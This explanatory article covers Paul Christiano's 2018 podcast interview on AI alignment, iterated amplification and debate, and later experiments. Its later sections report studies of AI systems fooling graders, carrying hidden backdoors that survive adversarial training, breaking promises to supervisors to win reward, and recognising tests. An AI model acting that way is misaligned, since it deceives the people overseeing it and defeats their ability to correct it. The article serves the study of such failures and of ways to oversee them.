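# Paul Christiano's October 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

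## The interview and the problem it addressed

In October 2018 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released a long interview with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI laboratory OpenAI, about how to build powerful AI systems that do what people want. It covers why Christiano expected this to be difficult, two training schemes meant to achieve it (iterated amplification and debate), how fast AI might transform the economy, and how people might gradually leave most decisions to machines. The interview brings together many ideas that Christiano had already published on a blog, and the host, who was not a specialist, kept asking for the reasons behind them.

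80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers in which they can do a lot of good. Robert Wiblin, its director of research at the time, hosted the episode, which is number 44 and came out on 2 October. Wiblin's producer, Keiran Harris, liked the first recording so much that Wiblin and Christiano recorded another 90 minutes. At nearly four hours, the episode was the longest interview that 80,000 Hours had published. Wiblin called it the top resource for people who wanted to influence how AI develops, and 80,000 Hours rebroadcast it in January 2020.

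Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to work at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, while remaining a technical adviser at the institute's successor.

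### What Christiano meant by alignment

By Christiano's definition, an AI system is aligned if it is "trying to do the thing" its builders want from it, and alignment is the problem of making such systems. The definition concerns a system's aims, not its competence. Christiano named better government as one use of AI, so take an invented example in which a finance ministry asks an AI system to draft a tax law. If the system tries to write the law the ministry wants but gets the revenue forecast wrong, it is aligned but incompetent. If it forecasts revenue perfectly but drafts whatever will earn it the highest approval rating, it is misaligned. More ability fixes the first system's fault but makes the second system more dangerous.

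"AI safety" was the broader term, covering anything that might go badly with AI and both the political and technical work that could improve the odds. Christiano thought the word "safety" was unfortunate. When machine learning researchers hear the alignment problem described, they tend to ask why it is called safety, since getting a system to do what its builders want is just building good AI. Christiano was happy to agree, but said this was no reason to spend less effort on the problem.

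Although developers write the code and choose the training, the problem is hard, partly because some goals are much harder to score than others. Machine learning improves a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores. Developers can easily score profit, visits to a website, or how often users press a button to say that the AI did well, but nobody has a comparable score for good policy or for helping people figure out what they want. A society that leaves its decisions to trained machines may therefore keep getting better at producing clicks while its government does not improve. Christiano's everyday example was the YouTube algorithm that picks the next video. If its goal is not the one its users would choose on reflection, it pushes the world towards people spending time on YouTube "rather than their lives being better".

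The YouTube case is mild, because people can see roughly what is going wrong. While a system is weak, its builders can look at what it does and reward what seems good to them. Once it understands a subject better than they do, what seems good to them can differ from what is good, and Christiano thought that even saying what the right behaviour would be then becomes philosophically difficult. Reliability is another problem, because a system can behave as its builders want throughout training and then do something catastrophically different in use.

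Christiano started from a utilitarian view. Future populations could be very large, so one should look for features of the present that alter the long-run course of civilisation. Extinction is the obvious candidate, and he added a change in which goals the world's most capable agents pursue, since agents with goals entrench themselves and are hard to dislodge. Humans, he remarked, bounce back if you try to kill them off. Passing control to AI systems that want something else seemed to him one of the easiest ways to send civilisation permanently in a bad direction.

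### Competition

The problem would be less urgent if developers could take their time, and Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". In 2018 nobody knew how to build AI that was both maximally effective and robustly beneficial, so anyone deploying it had to trade one against the other. A developer who accepts a weaker system for the sake of reliability loses ground to one who does not. Christiano expected that, by default, this pressure would push developers a long way towards AI that is good at acquiring influence or winning conflicts.

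Christiano found the phrase "arms race" too narrow for the pressure to develop AI quickly. If property were perfectly secure and everything worth having already belonged to someone, cautious people could keep their land and resources and develop AI as slowly as they pleased. But most resources are still unclaimed, and faster technology brings a larger share of them. If one country is ten years ahead of another, it will expand into space first and end up with more, without any fighting.

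Christiano then qualified the claim. He said that even without rivals, most people would want nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. Some of the problem would remain, though "maybe it would be a third as large". By that guess, competition accounts for about two thirds of the problem.

There are two ways to escape the trade-off. Developers can agree to forgo the more effective but less reliable systems, or researchers can make technical progress until reliability no longer reduces effectiveness. Christiano was pessimistic about any serious agreement that rested on trust alone, and compliance is hard to verify. Suppose firm A promises firm B to build only AI that meets some standard. To prove it, A must reveal so much that B could copy its research. Showing B the code on A's computers would not be enough, since that code might be there to hide the real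 project. The firms could instead let everything leak and develop AI jointly, but then someone has to compensate the leader, or the leader has to give up its lead willingly. Christiano thought this hardest where each side, such as the United States and China, believes it is ahead.

Christiano's own research aimed at a technical solution, but he has also continued to call for coordination. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano said in November 2026 that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, because if they later slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and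 race ahead.

### Prosaic AI

A researcher who wants to align powerful AI before it exists has to assume something about what it will be like. Christiano assumed it would be prosaic AI, meaning that developers would build it by scaling up known methods, with no fundamental surprise about the nature of intelligence. In deep learning, developers choose an objective, which is a way of scoring outputs, and a very broad class of models, such as large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly changes those numbers slightly to improve the score.

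Christiano did not insist that powerful AI would arrive this way, but he gave three reasons to study the case. First, it is concrete, so researchers can work on it now, whereas they can only speculate about other kinds of AI. Second, even if powerful AI needs further inventions, it will probably still use gradient descent on large models, and people who cannot use that method safely will have a hard time making the whole system safe. Third, the known methods might go further than most people guess. This possibility matters even to someone who thinks it unlikely, because if it happened, powerful AI would come as a surprise and leave little time to begin work on alignment.

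The assumption is also broader than it sounds. An alignment researcher can treat the AI as a black box that takes inputs, gives outputs, and adjusts over time to earn better scores. Its internal workings matter little, so alignment techniques might carry over intact to a future system that machine learning researchers would find quite unlike anything they were building in 2018.

Alignment researchers who assume a particular kind of AI may prepare for the wrong one. Someone working on alignment in the 1960s, for example, might have prepared for expert systems, programs that combine a large stock of facts with rules for reasoning about them, and AI research has since moved on. Christiano did not feel bad about this hypothetical researcher, because many of the philosophical difficulties are the same for both kinds of AI, and a field gets practice from solving a series of concrete problems even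 if some of the solutions go unused. He also guessed that a researcher surveying the options in 1990 would have given more than a tenth of their attention to something like present-day neural networks, so they would not have been choosing blindly.

Two groups reject the programme. Some people doubt that scaling up existing methods will produce very capable AI, and Christiano answers them with an argument from evolution. Others, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, think this might happen but believe nobody could align the resulting systems.

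### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced general intelligence through a crude search in which genomes vary at random, the organisms that reproduce best pass theirs on, and the cycle repeats. Machine learning is also a search through a huge space for whatever scores well. Christiano therefore argued that the known methods would produce general intelligence with enough computing power, and the dispute is over how much is enough. A naive count, based on the neurons of every organism that has ever lived, suggests that scaling up the experiments of 2018 by about 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, would certainly be enough.

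That figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Engineers may search more efficiently than natural selection did, and bigger budgets and faster computers would close part of the gap. Christiano noted that computing had already advanced by more than 20 orders of magnitude. But the count might leave out several important things, in which case the true figure could be higher.

One objection is that intelligence may have evolved only because its surroundings were so rich, and that no simulation could match them. Christiano replied that most of the relevant complexity comes from other organisms, which a simulated evolution would produce anyway. In his view, the fine detail of physics hardly matters. If the real rules for how materials break were replaced with some other complicated rules, early humans would have done about as well. The real physics starts to matter when people build technology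 that exploits it, and by then human-level intelligence has already evolved.

A count of neurons could also miss computation inside individual cells or in the growth of the embryo. Christiano argued that the brain uses a huge amount of energy to send electrical pulses over long distances, which would be strange if the interesting computation were happening elsewhere. Each pulse carries few bits, most of them in its timing, so one can estimate how much information moves around. Wiblin then asked whether the structure of artificial networks might limit what they can learn. Christiano thought this was again a question of computing power, because evolution also searched over brain designs, and in the worst case engineers could run a search at the same level.

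He conceded more about traits whose value becomes clear only over a lifetime. Testing a proposed form of curiosity or play may require simulating many whole human lives. A search may still find such traits if they are simple, but if they are complex, brute force could take an impractical amount of computation, and people would have to understand the traits first.

A subtler worry is that evolution got lucky. Intelligent life may almost never appear, and humans would still see a success because they could only exist on a planet where it did. The human case would then be poor evidence of how much searching it takes to produce intelligence. Christiano answered with an argument from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are pretty smart, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm, so substantial intelligence evolved independently at least twice. Observers must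 find themselves on a planet where any unlikely step happened once, but their existence doesn't require it to have happened again in a separate lineage. Any such step therefore very probably came before the two lineages split, and so before vertebrates existed. A step that early would be a problem for someone trying to rerun evolution from bacteria, but much less of one for someone starting with neural networks.

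Christiano allowed that evolution could still have gotten lucky somewhere between the octopus and humans, but birds and mammals also seem to have become very intelligent independently, which makes the lucky step hard to place. Luck at that stage would also give no reason to expect machine learning to stall around its 2018 level, which was below that of an octopus.

Even if every reply succeeds, the argument shows only that known methods suffice at some scale, possibly one that nobody can afford. To assess nearer-term prospects, Christiano had to rely on a looser comparison: the systems of 2018 were plausibly about as sophisticated as insects, though he called this "totally unclear". People who focus on brain size would say that machines had come a substantial part of the way, while those who focus on reasoning would say that nearly all the distance remained, because insects do almost no reasoning.

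By late 2026 scaled-up machine learning had covered much of it, with far less than 20 orders of magnitude of extra computing power. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had produced in about a month. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a reasonable chance developers would have systems much better than humans at almost everything within a year. The method is still recognisably prosaic. Christiano's September statement describes developers training AI agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, "to get as much reward as they can".

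The comparison with animals has held up less well. Insects can move nimbly but can't prove theorems, and AI has developed these abilities in roughly the reverse order. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI-controlled robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

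## Iterated amplification and debate

Training an AI system requires someone who can tell good work from bad. As an example of work that people can't judge, Christiano described an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large share of what the AI could do for them. If they approve designs blindly and reward good results, they are back to training on an easily scored outcome such as profit. Christiano wanted people to reward a decision because they understood why it was good. The problem could also arise early, since an AI may be far ahead of people in one field while lagging behind them in most others.

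Christiano observed that the usual arguments for despair assume a mere human is trying to train a superintelligence. Many existing techniques also depend, sometimes implicitly, on an overseer who understands what the AI is doing. The overseer is the person, or the person with AI assistants, who judges the AI's behaviour during training. He therefore split alignment into two problems: training an aligned AI when the overseer is smarter than it, and producing an overseer that smart. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build the overseer from the AI being trained.

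### Twenty slightly weaker copies

Training begins with a weak AI that a human can judge unaided. As the AI approaches human ability, the human starts to use several copies of it as assistants, and this team trains a slightly more capable version. Copies of that version then assist in the next round, and so on. Amplification is the human working with these assistants. In distillation, a single faster model learns to reproduce what the human and the assistants can do together.

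Wiblin asked how the overseers could be smarter than the system they were trying to build. Christiano answered by imagining one smart person whose decisions are checked by 20 people who are very slightly less smart. In machine learning, the gap would be a single step of gradient descent. If the model thinks for two seconds before each decision, 20 slightly weaker copies thinking for two seconds each have 40 seconds in total and can divide up the work. He said it was an open question whether they could divide it well enough.

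The team has to score the model's behaviour. It breaks the question of how good an action was into easier questions, then combines the answers into a reward. Training cannot push the model towards better decisions than the team can recognise. The team also has to check that the model will behave well in situations that training did not cover, perhaps by inventing situations meant to trip it up or by inspecting its internal workings. Christiano said that nobody understood this check well.

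Each round must also gain more ability than it loses. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), amplification raises ability from X to X + a and distillation then loses d, so the round is worth running only if a is greater than d. This condition does not cover alignment, which every round must preserve as well.

### The permutation experiment

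*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), published in the month of the interview, tests the scheme on five toy problems. The simplest uses a permutation, a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same number. The model is given the rule and has to work out where a number ends up after the rule is applied many times.

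In a simple example, a rule sends each of seven numbers to another: 1→4, 4→2, 2→6, 6→3, 3→7, 7→5, 5→1. The overseer wants to find where 1 ends up after five steps. It can look up only single steps, but it knows that five steps are two steps, two more, and then one. It asks the model for two steps from 1 and gets 2, then asks for two steps from 2 and gets 3. Finally, it looks up the single step from 3 and gets 7. Following the rule one step at a time (4, 2, 6, 3, 7) gives the same answer.

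At the start the model answers at random, so the overseer can rely only on its own lookups, which are enough for two or three steps. The model learns to give those answers directly. The overseer can then combine them to answer questions that take 4 to 7 steps. Once the model has learned these, the overseer can handle 8 to 15 steps, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. Nobody supplies the answers to the hard questions. The finished model may find a shortcut instead of keeping the overseer's method.

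In the other tasks, the model had to evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find distances in a network, and find the root of the tree containing a given item. To save the overseer's time, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and used that model to generate training data. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, and took about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

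This is decent evidence that the bootstrapping can be stable, which wasn't guaranteed. If the model got 1% of the two- and three-step questions wrong, and errors compounded each time the overseer combined two answers, about 15% of answers would be wrong by the last stage.

But the overseer in these experiments was a short program, not a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Five steps can be split into two, two and one, but there is no plainly valid way to split up a transit plan. For that case they imagined copies of the model estimating construction costs, forecasting use and looking for groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly. A person would weigh the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. They were hopeful because the copies don't need to work together efficiently. The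 model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies also have no office politics and can work one after another.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different way to help the judge. One AI recommends an action, another attacks the recommendation, and the first replies. After a fixed number of short statements, a human decides which AI was more honest and helpful. Each AI argues for whatever it expects the judge to favour, and neither is assigned to lie. The hope is that honest arguments will win.

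A short debate can test a very large argument. Suppose the case for the accelerator design rests on five claims, each of those on five more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has 5⁶ = 15,625 facts, far too many for the judge to check. But the critic picks the claim it thinks weakest at each level, so the debate covers only six claims and the judge checks one fact. If the critic loses even though it could choose which claims to challenge, the judge has reason to believe that every other line of attack would have failed too.

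Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. If both debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, because training may never find optimal play even if it exists. The paper grants that the PSPACE result makes it tempting to think a human could supervise AI on all such problems.

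The tree argument also assumes that the critic knows where the flaw is. If one of the 15,625 facts is false and the critic cannot tell which, a random line of attack has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reaching it. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem, and in 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to reduce it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but it too is limited to "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answer does not change when the sub-answers are slightly off.

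The 2018 paper's experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Two AIs each declared a digit and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. According to OpenAI, one debater was honest and the other tried to make the judge guess wrong. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The dishonest debater could choose which pixels to reveal but could not invent any, which makes honesty easier to defend than in ordinary argument.

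Christiano's main doubt was whether debate favours accurate answers or answers that are easy to defend. Human bias is one reason it might go wrong, but he worried more about the structure of debate itself, even with a judge who reasons well. He imagined a smart person who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists who disagree about the result of an accelerator experiment. The judge has to pick the right side without ever gaining a working picture of quantum mechanics. He could imagine this working, but found the prospect "incredibly intimidating", and he thought society had a poor record of bridging such large gaps in expertise. Truthful statements are also a tiny subset of what a debater could say, so without further information one would expect something else to win, such as the slickest soundbite.

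In response, Christiano suggested that there may be a level of judgement above which longer debates keep converging on the truth, though he did not know whether it exists or whether humans are above it. If the judge is too weak, the debaters learn to say whatever sways that judge. A better judge can get easy questions right by gut feeling. A short debate judged by gut feeling should then settle slightly harder questions, and a long debate that the judge decides by using a short one should settle harder ones still. Christiano thought a judge who errs at random 40% of the time would be fine, because the errors average out in training, but one who is consistently wrong about some kind of question would teach the AI to be wrong about it too.

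Christiano thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, since both use AI to help people evaluate AI. In amplification, an independent copy of the AI answers the smaller questions, whereas in debate they are answered by a debater with a stake in the overall result.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Some critics held that organising 20 AIs into a team that is aligned and smarter than its members is already the whole alignment problem, so anyone who could do it would not need the rest of the scheme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case at length in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

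Yudkowsky began by arguing that a system of good parts need not be good. Christiano had described to him a team of people who each work for a single day and pass questions along, with nobody knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows only English but follows rules that let a larger system converse in Chinese. That person could not use the system to order the dinner they wanted. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, the workers can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. If they arrive knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, he did not see how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He could only imagine them blindly executing the steps of some smarter program whose aims they could not check.

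Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that added ability without adding harmful pressures. He agreed that a team of aligned agents could still carry out misaligned optimisation, and that "then we're back to square one". He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment.

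Yudkowsky also criticized distillation. He found the idea of exactly copying a trustworthy person exciting because the copy would be trustworthy too, with no hidden behavior. By contrast, an AI that learns to write programs for solving a Rubik's Cube might write one that also sends out mobile-phone signals, and no amount of testing on cubes would reveal it. But he argued that an AI able to copy a person exactly would already have to be extremely powerful, and that an inexact copy might not be trustworthy. He concluded that the scheme could not deliver an aligned powerful AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

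Christiano, who also did not expect perfect imitation, was relying on the reliability checks and on a smarter overseer with some view into the weaker model's thinking. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. He accepted that amplification needs a premise beyond its parts being good, but the exchange left open whether anyone could supply that premise. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

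### Experiments with people and language models

The premise about decomposition can be tested on humans. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) wrote that amplification by imitation, with unlimited training, approaches a massive tree of people consulting one another. If hard problems require flashes of insight that such a tree cannot reproduce, the AI will not solve them.

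Ought, a research organisation, set out to study this with real people under the name factored cognition, which means solving a hard task by splitting it into small pieces that can each be done without understanding the whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens it to debate, which similarly narrows a dispute to a claim that is easy to check. In Wiblin and Harris's second interview with Christiano, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), he said that Ought was starting to scale up its experiments and that OpenAI had just hired two people to expand its own. He also said that experiments on the two schemes were converging, with people who had started from amplification running tests that looked like debate, and vice versa.

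Decomposition has not been decisively tested. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is still an open question which tasks people can usefully split up. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) considers it hard to scale human decomposition to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to split them up so that a human-level AI can judge the pieces. That may well be practical, but it relies on the system that needs overseeing to understand the whole task, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared.

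Researchers have tested debate far more than amplification. Early successes often came from experiments in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. Across several experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either side, barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining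 several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

Debate did make people more accurate, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results for AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 started as high as GPT-5.2 but appeared to get worse, which counts against the idea that debate helps every judge above some threshold of quality, though its drop could be chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate tended to entrench it, and the model's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

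Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a more specific account of when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit, which fits poorly with a theory that relies on many levels of argument and counter-argument. But these tasks may not have needed that depth, since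 a single counterexample is enough to show that a program is faulty.

These experiments used debate to inform a judge, but Irving and his co-authors had proposed it as a way to train AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up through many further training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for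 this.

Debate training in the Gemini experiment worked only with a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment the same year, saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge in the Gemini experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it needed much less help from the debate than a layperson listening to two quantum physicists would.

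## How hard alignment is, and what Christiano advised people to work on

In 2018 nobody knew whether amplification or debate would work. Christiano thought the largest uncertainty about how AI would turn out was how hard alignment is. He ranked how people would behave second, specifically how much they would invest and whether they could reach agreements. He thought technical research done in advance mattered less than either, but was by far the easiest to increase.

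The most pessimistic view he discussed was MIRI's. Its researchers thought it was almost certainly impossible to align prosaic AI, which is built by scaling up known methods. They wanted to understand intelligent reasoning well enough to design it, instead of letting gradient descent find a way of thinking that nobody had examined. Much of their published work was therefore abstract, including work on what it means for an agent to make a good decision when it is part of the world it is reasoning about.

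Many machine-learning researchers expected things to be mostly okay. They thought AI systems would sometimes do bad things and people would learn to correct them as part of their normal work. Some took offence at the suggestion that their field would fail to do its job. Christiano replied that discussing the problem was part of the job. He thought their relaxed view might well turn out to be right, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident of it. Even a 50% chance that the problem is easy only halves the value of working on it.

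Christiano thought a solution to alignment for prosaic AI was somewhat more likely than not. Wiblin asked how the disagreement with MIRI would look to someone visiting the world 50 years later. Christiano gave a 50 to 60% chance that his own view would look clearly right and a 10 to 20% chance that it would look clearly wrong. The remaining 20 to 40% covers less clear outcomes, such as both sides having been wrong in important ways.

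These odds affect which work is worth doing. Yudkowsky had argued that if success needs many things to go right at once, fixing one of them might raise the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the odds are already near even, the same fix helps far more. So Christiano could favour modest improvements that would look pointless to someone at MIRI.

### The argument from evolution about goals

MIRI argues that training could go wrong even if designers had a perfect objective, one that scored behaviour exactly by how good it is for people. The objective can only score what a system does during training, and systems with quite different aims may behave equally well there and get the same score. Training may therefore produce a capable system that has some other aim and behaves well only until its circumstances change.

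Evolution is the main example. It selected organisms for producing offspring, yet the people it produced want many things besides children. Acting on those wants led to plenty of offspring in ancestral conditions, but it often doesn't now that people have contraception. A designer trying to breed creatures devoted to reproduction would not have got what they wanted.

MIRI separately worried about whether anyone could construct a good objective at all. The objection that amplification presupposes a solution is part of this worry.

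Christiano agreed that the evolutionary case reveals a possible problem. It doesn't show that the problem would resist a serious attempt to solve it, because evolution involved no such attempt. Designers can use adversarial training, searching for inputs on which a model behaves badly and training it on them. In the evolutionary story, an adversary who noticed that people care about art would fill the world with chances to make art, then select against anyone who made it instead of having children. Christiano conceded that this sounds evil, and asked listeners to imagine that the goal was something good instead of offspring.

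Designers can also keep correcting a system as the world changes, whereas human circumstances changed much faster than natural selection could follow. People at MIRI doubted that slow, poorly informed humans could usefully steer the training of much smarter machines. Christiano expected the current generation of AI systems to take over most of that work, guided by what people would have said. He admitted that this handover is awkward, because if people stopped giving input in 2042, the system they trusted would have had no training on the events of 2043.

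He also replied that designers can aim for something easier than an exact notion of human flourishing. Being really helpful and not killing everyone seemed to him more achievable across many environments. In 2019 he told Wiblin and Harris that he had once thought an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think it mostly needs to understand what people mean by staying informed, staying in control and being able to change course.

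AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, contains a reply based on animal breeding. Christiano thought people might succeed if they tried to breed a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans. MIRI's answer was that the animal would not stay friendly if its intelligence or situation changed radically. Christiano did not see why it had to, since it could help breed a slightly smarter friendly animal, and so on. The example weakens the claim that selection always produces the wrong aims, but breeders have never had to judge the temperament of an animal clever enough to fake friendliness.

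Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about what counts as success. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) wrote that Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a place as humans were in when they built that generation. MIRI wanted assurance about all later generations as well. But Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI would have settled for a narrow system that did one useful thing without destroying the world.

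Part of Christiano's optimism came from theoretical computer science, where well-defined problems tend to be either provably impossible or solvable within a hundred years, often within ten. He thought a few failed attempts were little evidence of which kind of problem alignment was. He was also unimpressed by the argument that safe AI is a tiny target in the space of possible programs, since the same is true of tax software, which people manage to write.

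### What adversarial training can miss

In the 2019 conversation Christiano described a formal obstruction to adversarial training. A model might misbehave only under a condition that is easy to recognise but hard to produce. For example, it might turn malicious only when its input contains the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The model can verify the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary who cannot factor the number will never find the input that reveals the problem.

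Christiano saw two possible ways around this. The adversary might only have to show that a bad input could conceivably exist, without producing one. Or researchers might look inside the model and notice that its behaviour depends on a condition it shouldn't. He thought either might work, but MIRI thought neither addressed the real problem.

Hubinger and colleagues tested something close to this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behavior with adversarial training. The models learned to behave on the adversary's prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, and they became better at distinguishing the two. The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a flaw instead of removing it, but not that ordinary training would create one, because the researchers planted the flaw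 themselves.

### Evidence from training runs

In 2019, AI Impacts asked Christiano what would change his mind. He said he would watch whether AI systems became deceptive despite modest efforts to prevent it, and how they responded to simple oversight. Researchers now have evidence on both questions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether OpenAI's o3 was serving its developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers studied saved versions of the model from a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership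 valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. Earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test with harmless preferences about coding style, the model followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the shift toward the grader does not look like the result of a general tendency to believe documents.

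This supports MIRI's premise that good behaviour in training can come from the wrong aim. It fits the evolutionary analogy less well, because people mostly don't care about reproductive fitness as such, whereas these versions of o3 seem to have pursued something very close to what they were scored on in training. Such a system may behave well as long as its behaviour is reliably graded and the grade influences it. Højmark and colleagues worry about what it does when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool.

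They also argue that a wider range of training situations may not help, because a competent reward-seeker does whatever the grader wants in each new situation, which leaves nothing to penalise. If they are right, adversarial training has a problem even when the adversary searches well. There is some evidence for a weaker version of their argument. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues trained o3 against covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage, which cut the rate of such behaviour from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training generalised significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

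Christiano had hoped for test cases that an AI could not distinguish from real ones, but such tests are becoming difficult to create. OpenAI found that by the end of capability training, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

Continued correction faces a related difficulty if models try to influence their own training. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes change their current behavior because of how it will affect later saved versions, which they sometimes call future versions of themselves. A model that did this to protect goals its developers wanted would help keep training on course, roughly as Christiano hoped, but a model with bad goals could protect those goals in the same way.

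Work on looking inside models is going better. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of reasoning about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, researchers also changed the model's behaviour by suppressing its internal representation of the grader. Adversarial training alone now looks weaker than Christiano suggested in 2018, but his wider case never depended on it alone. None of these results shows that MIRI was right to believe that prosaic AI is impossible to align.

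### How Christiano's estimates changed

Christiano's later estimates measure different things, so they don't form a simple trend. In August 2019 he told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He counted only alignment failures in his narrow sense, not other ways AI could go badly. He called the figure made up and said it would be higher if AI came soon.

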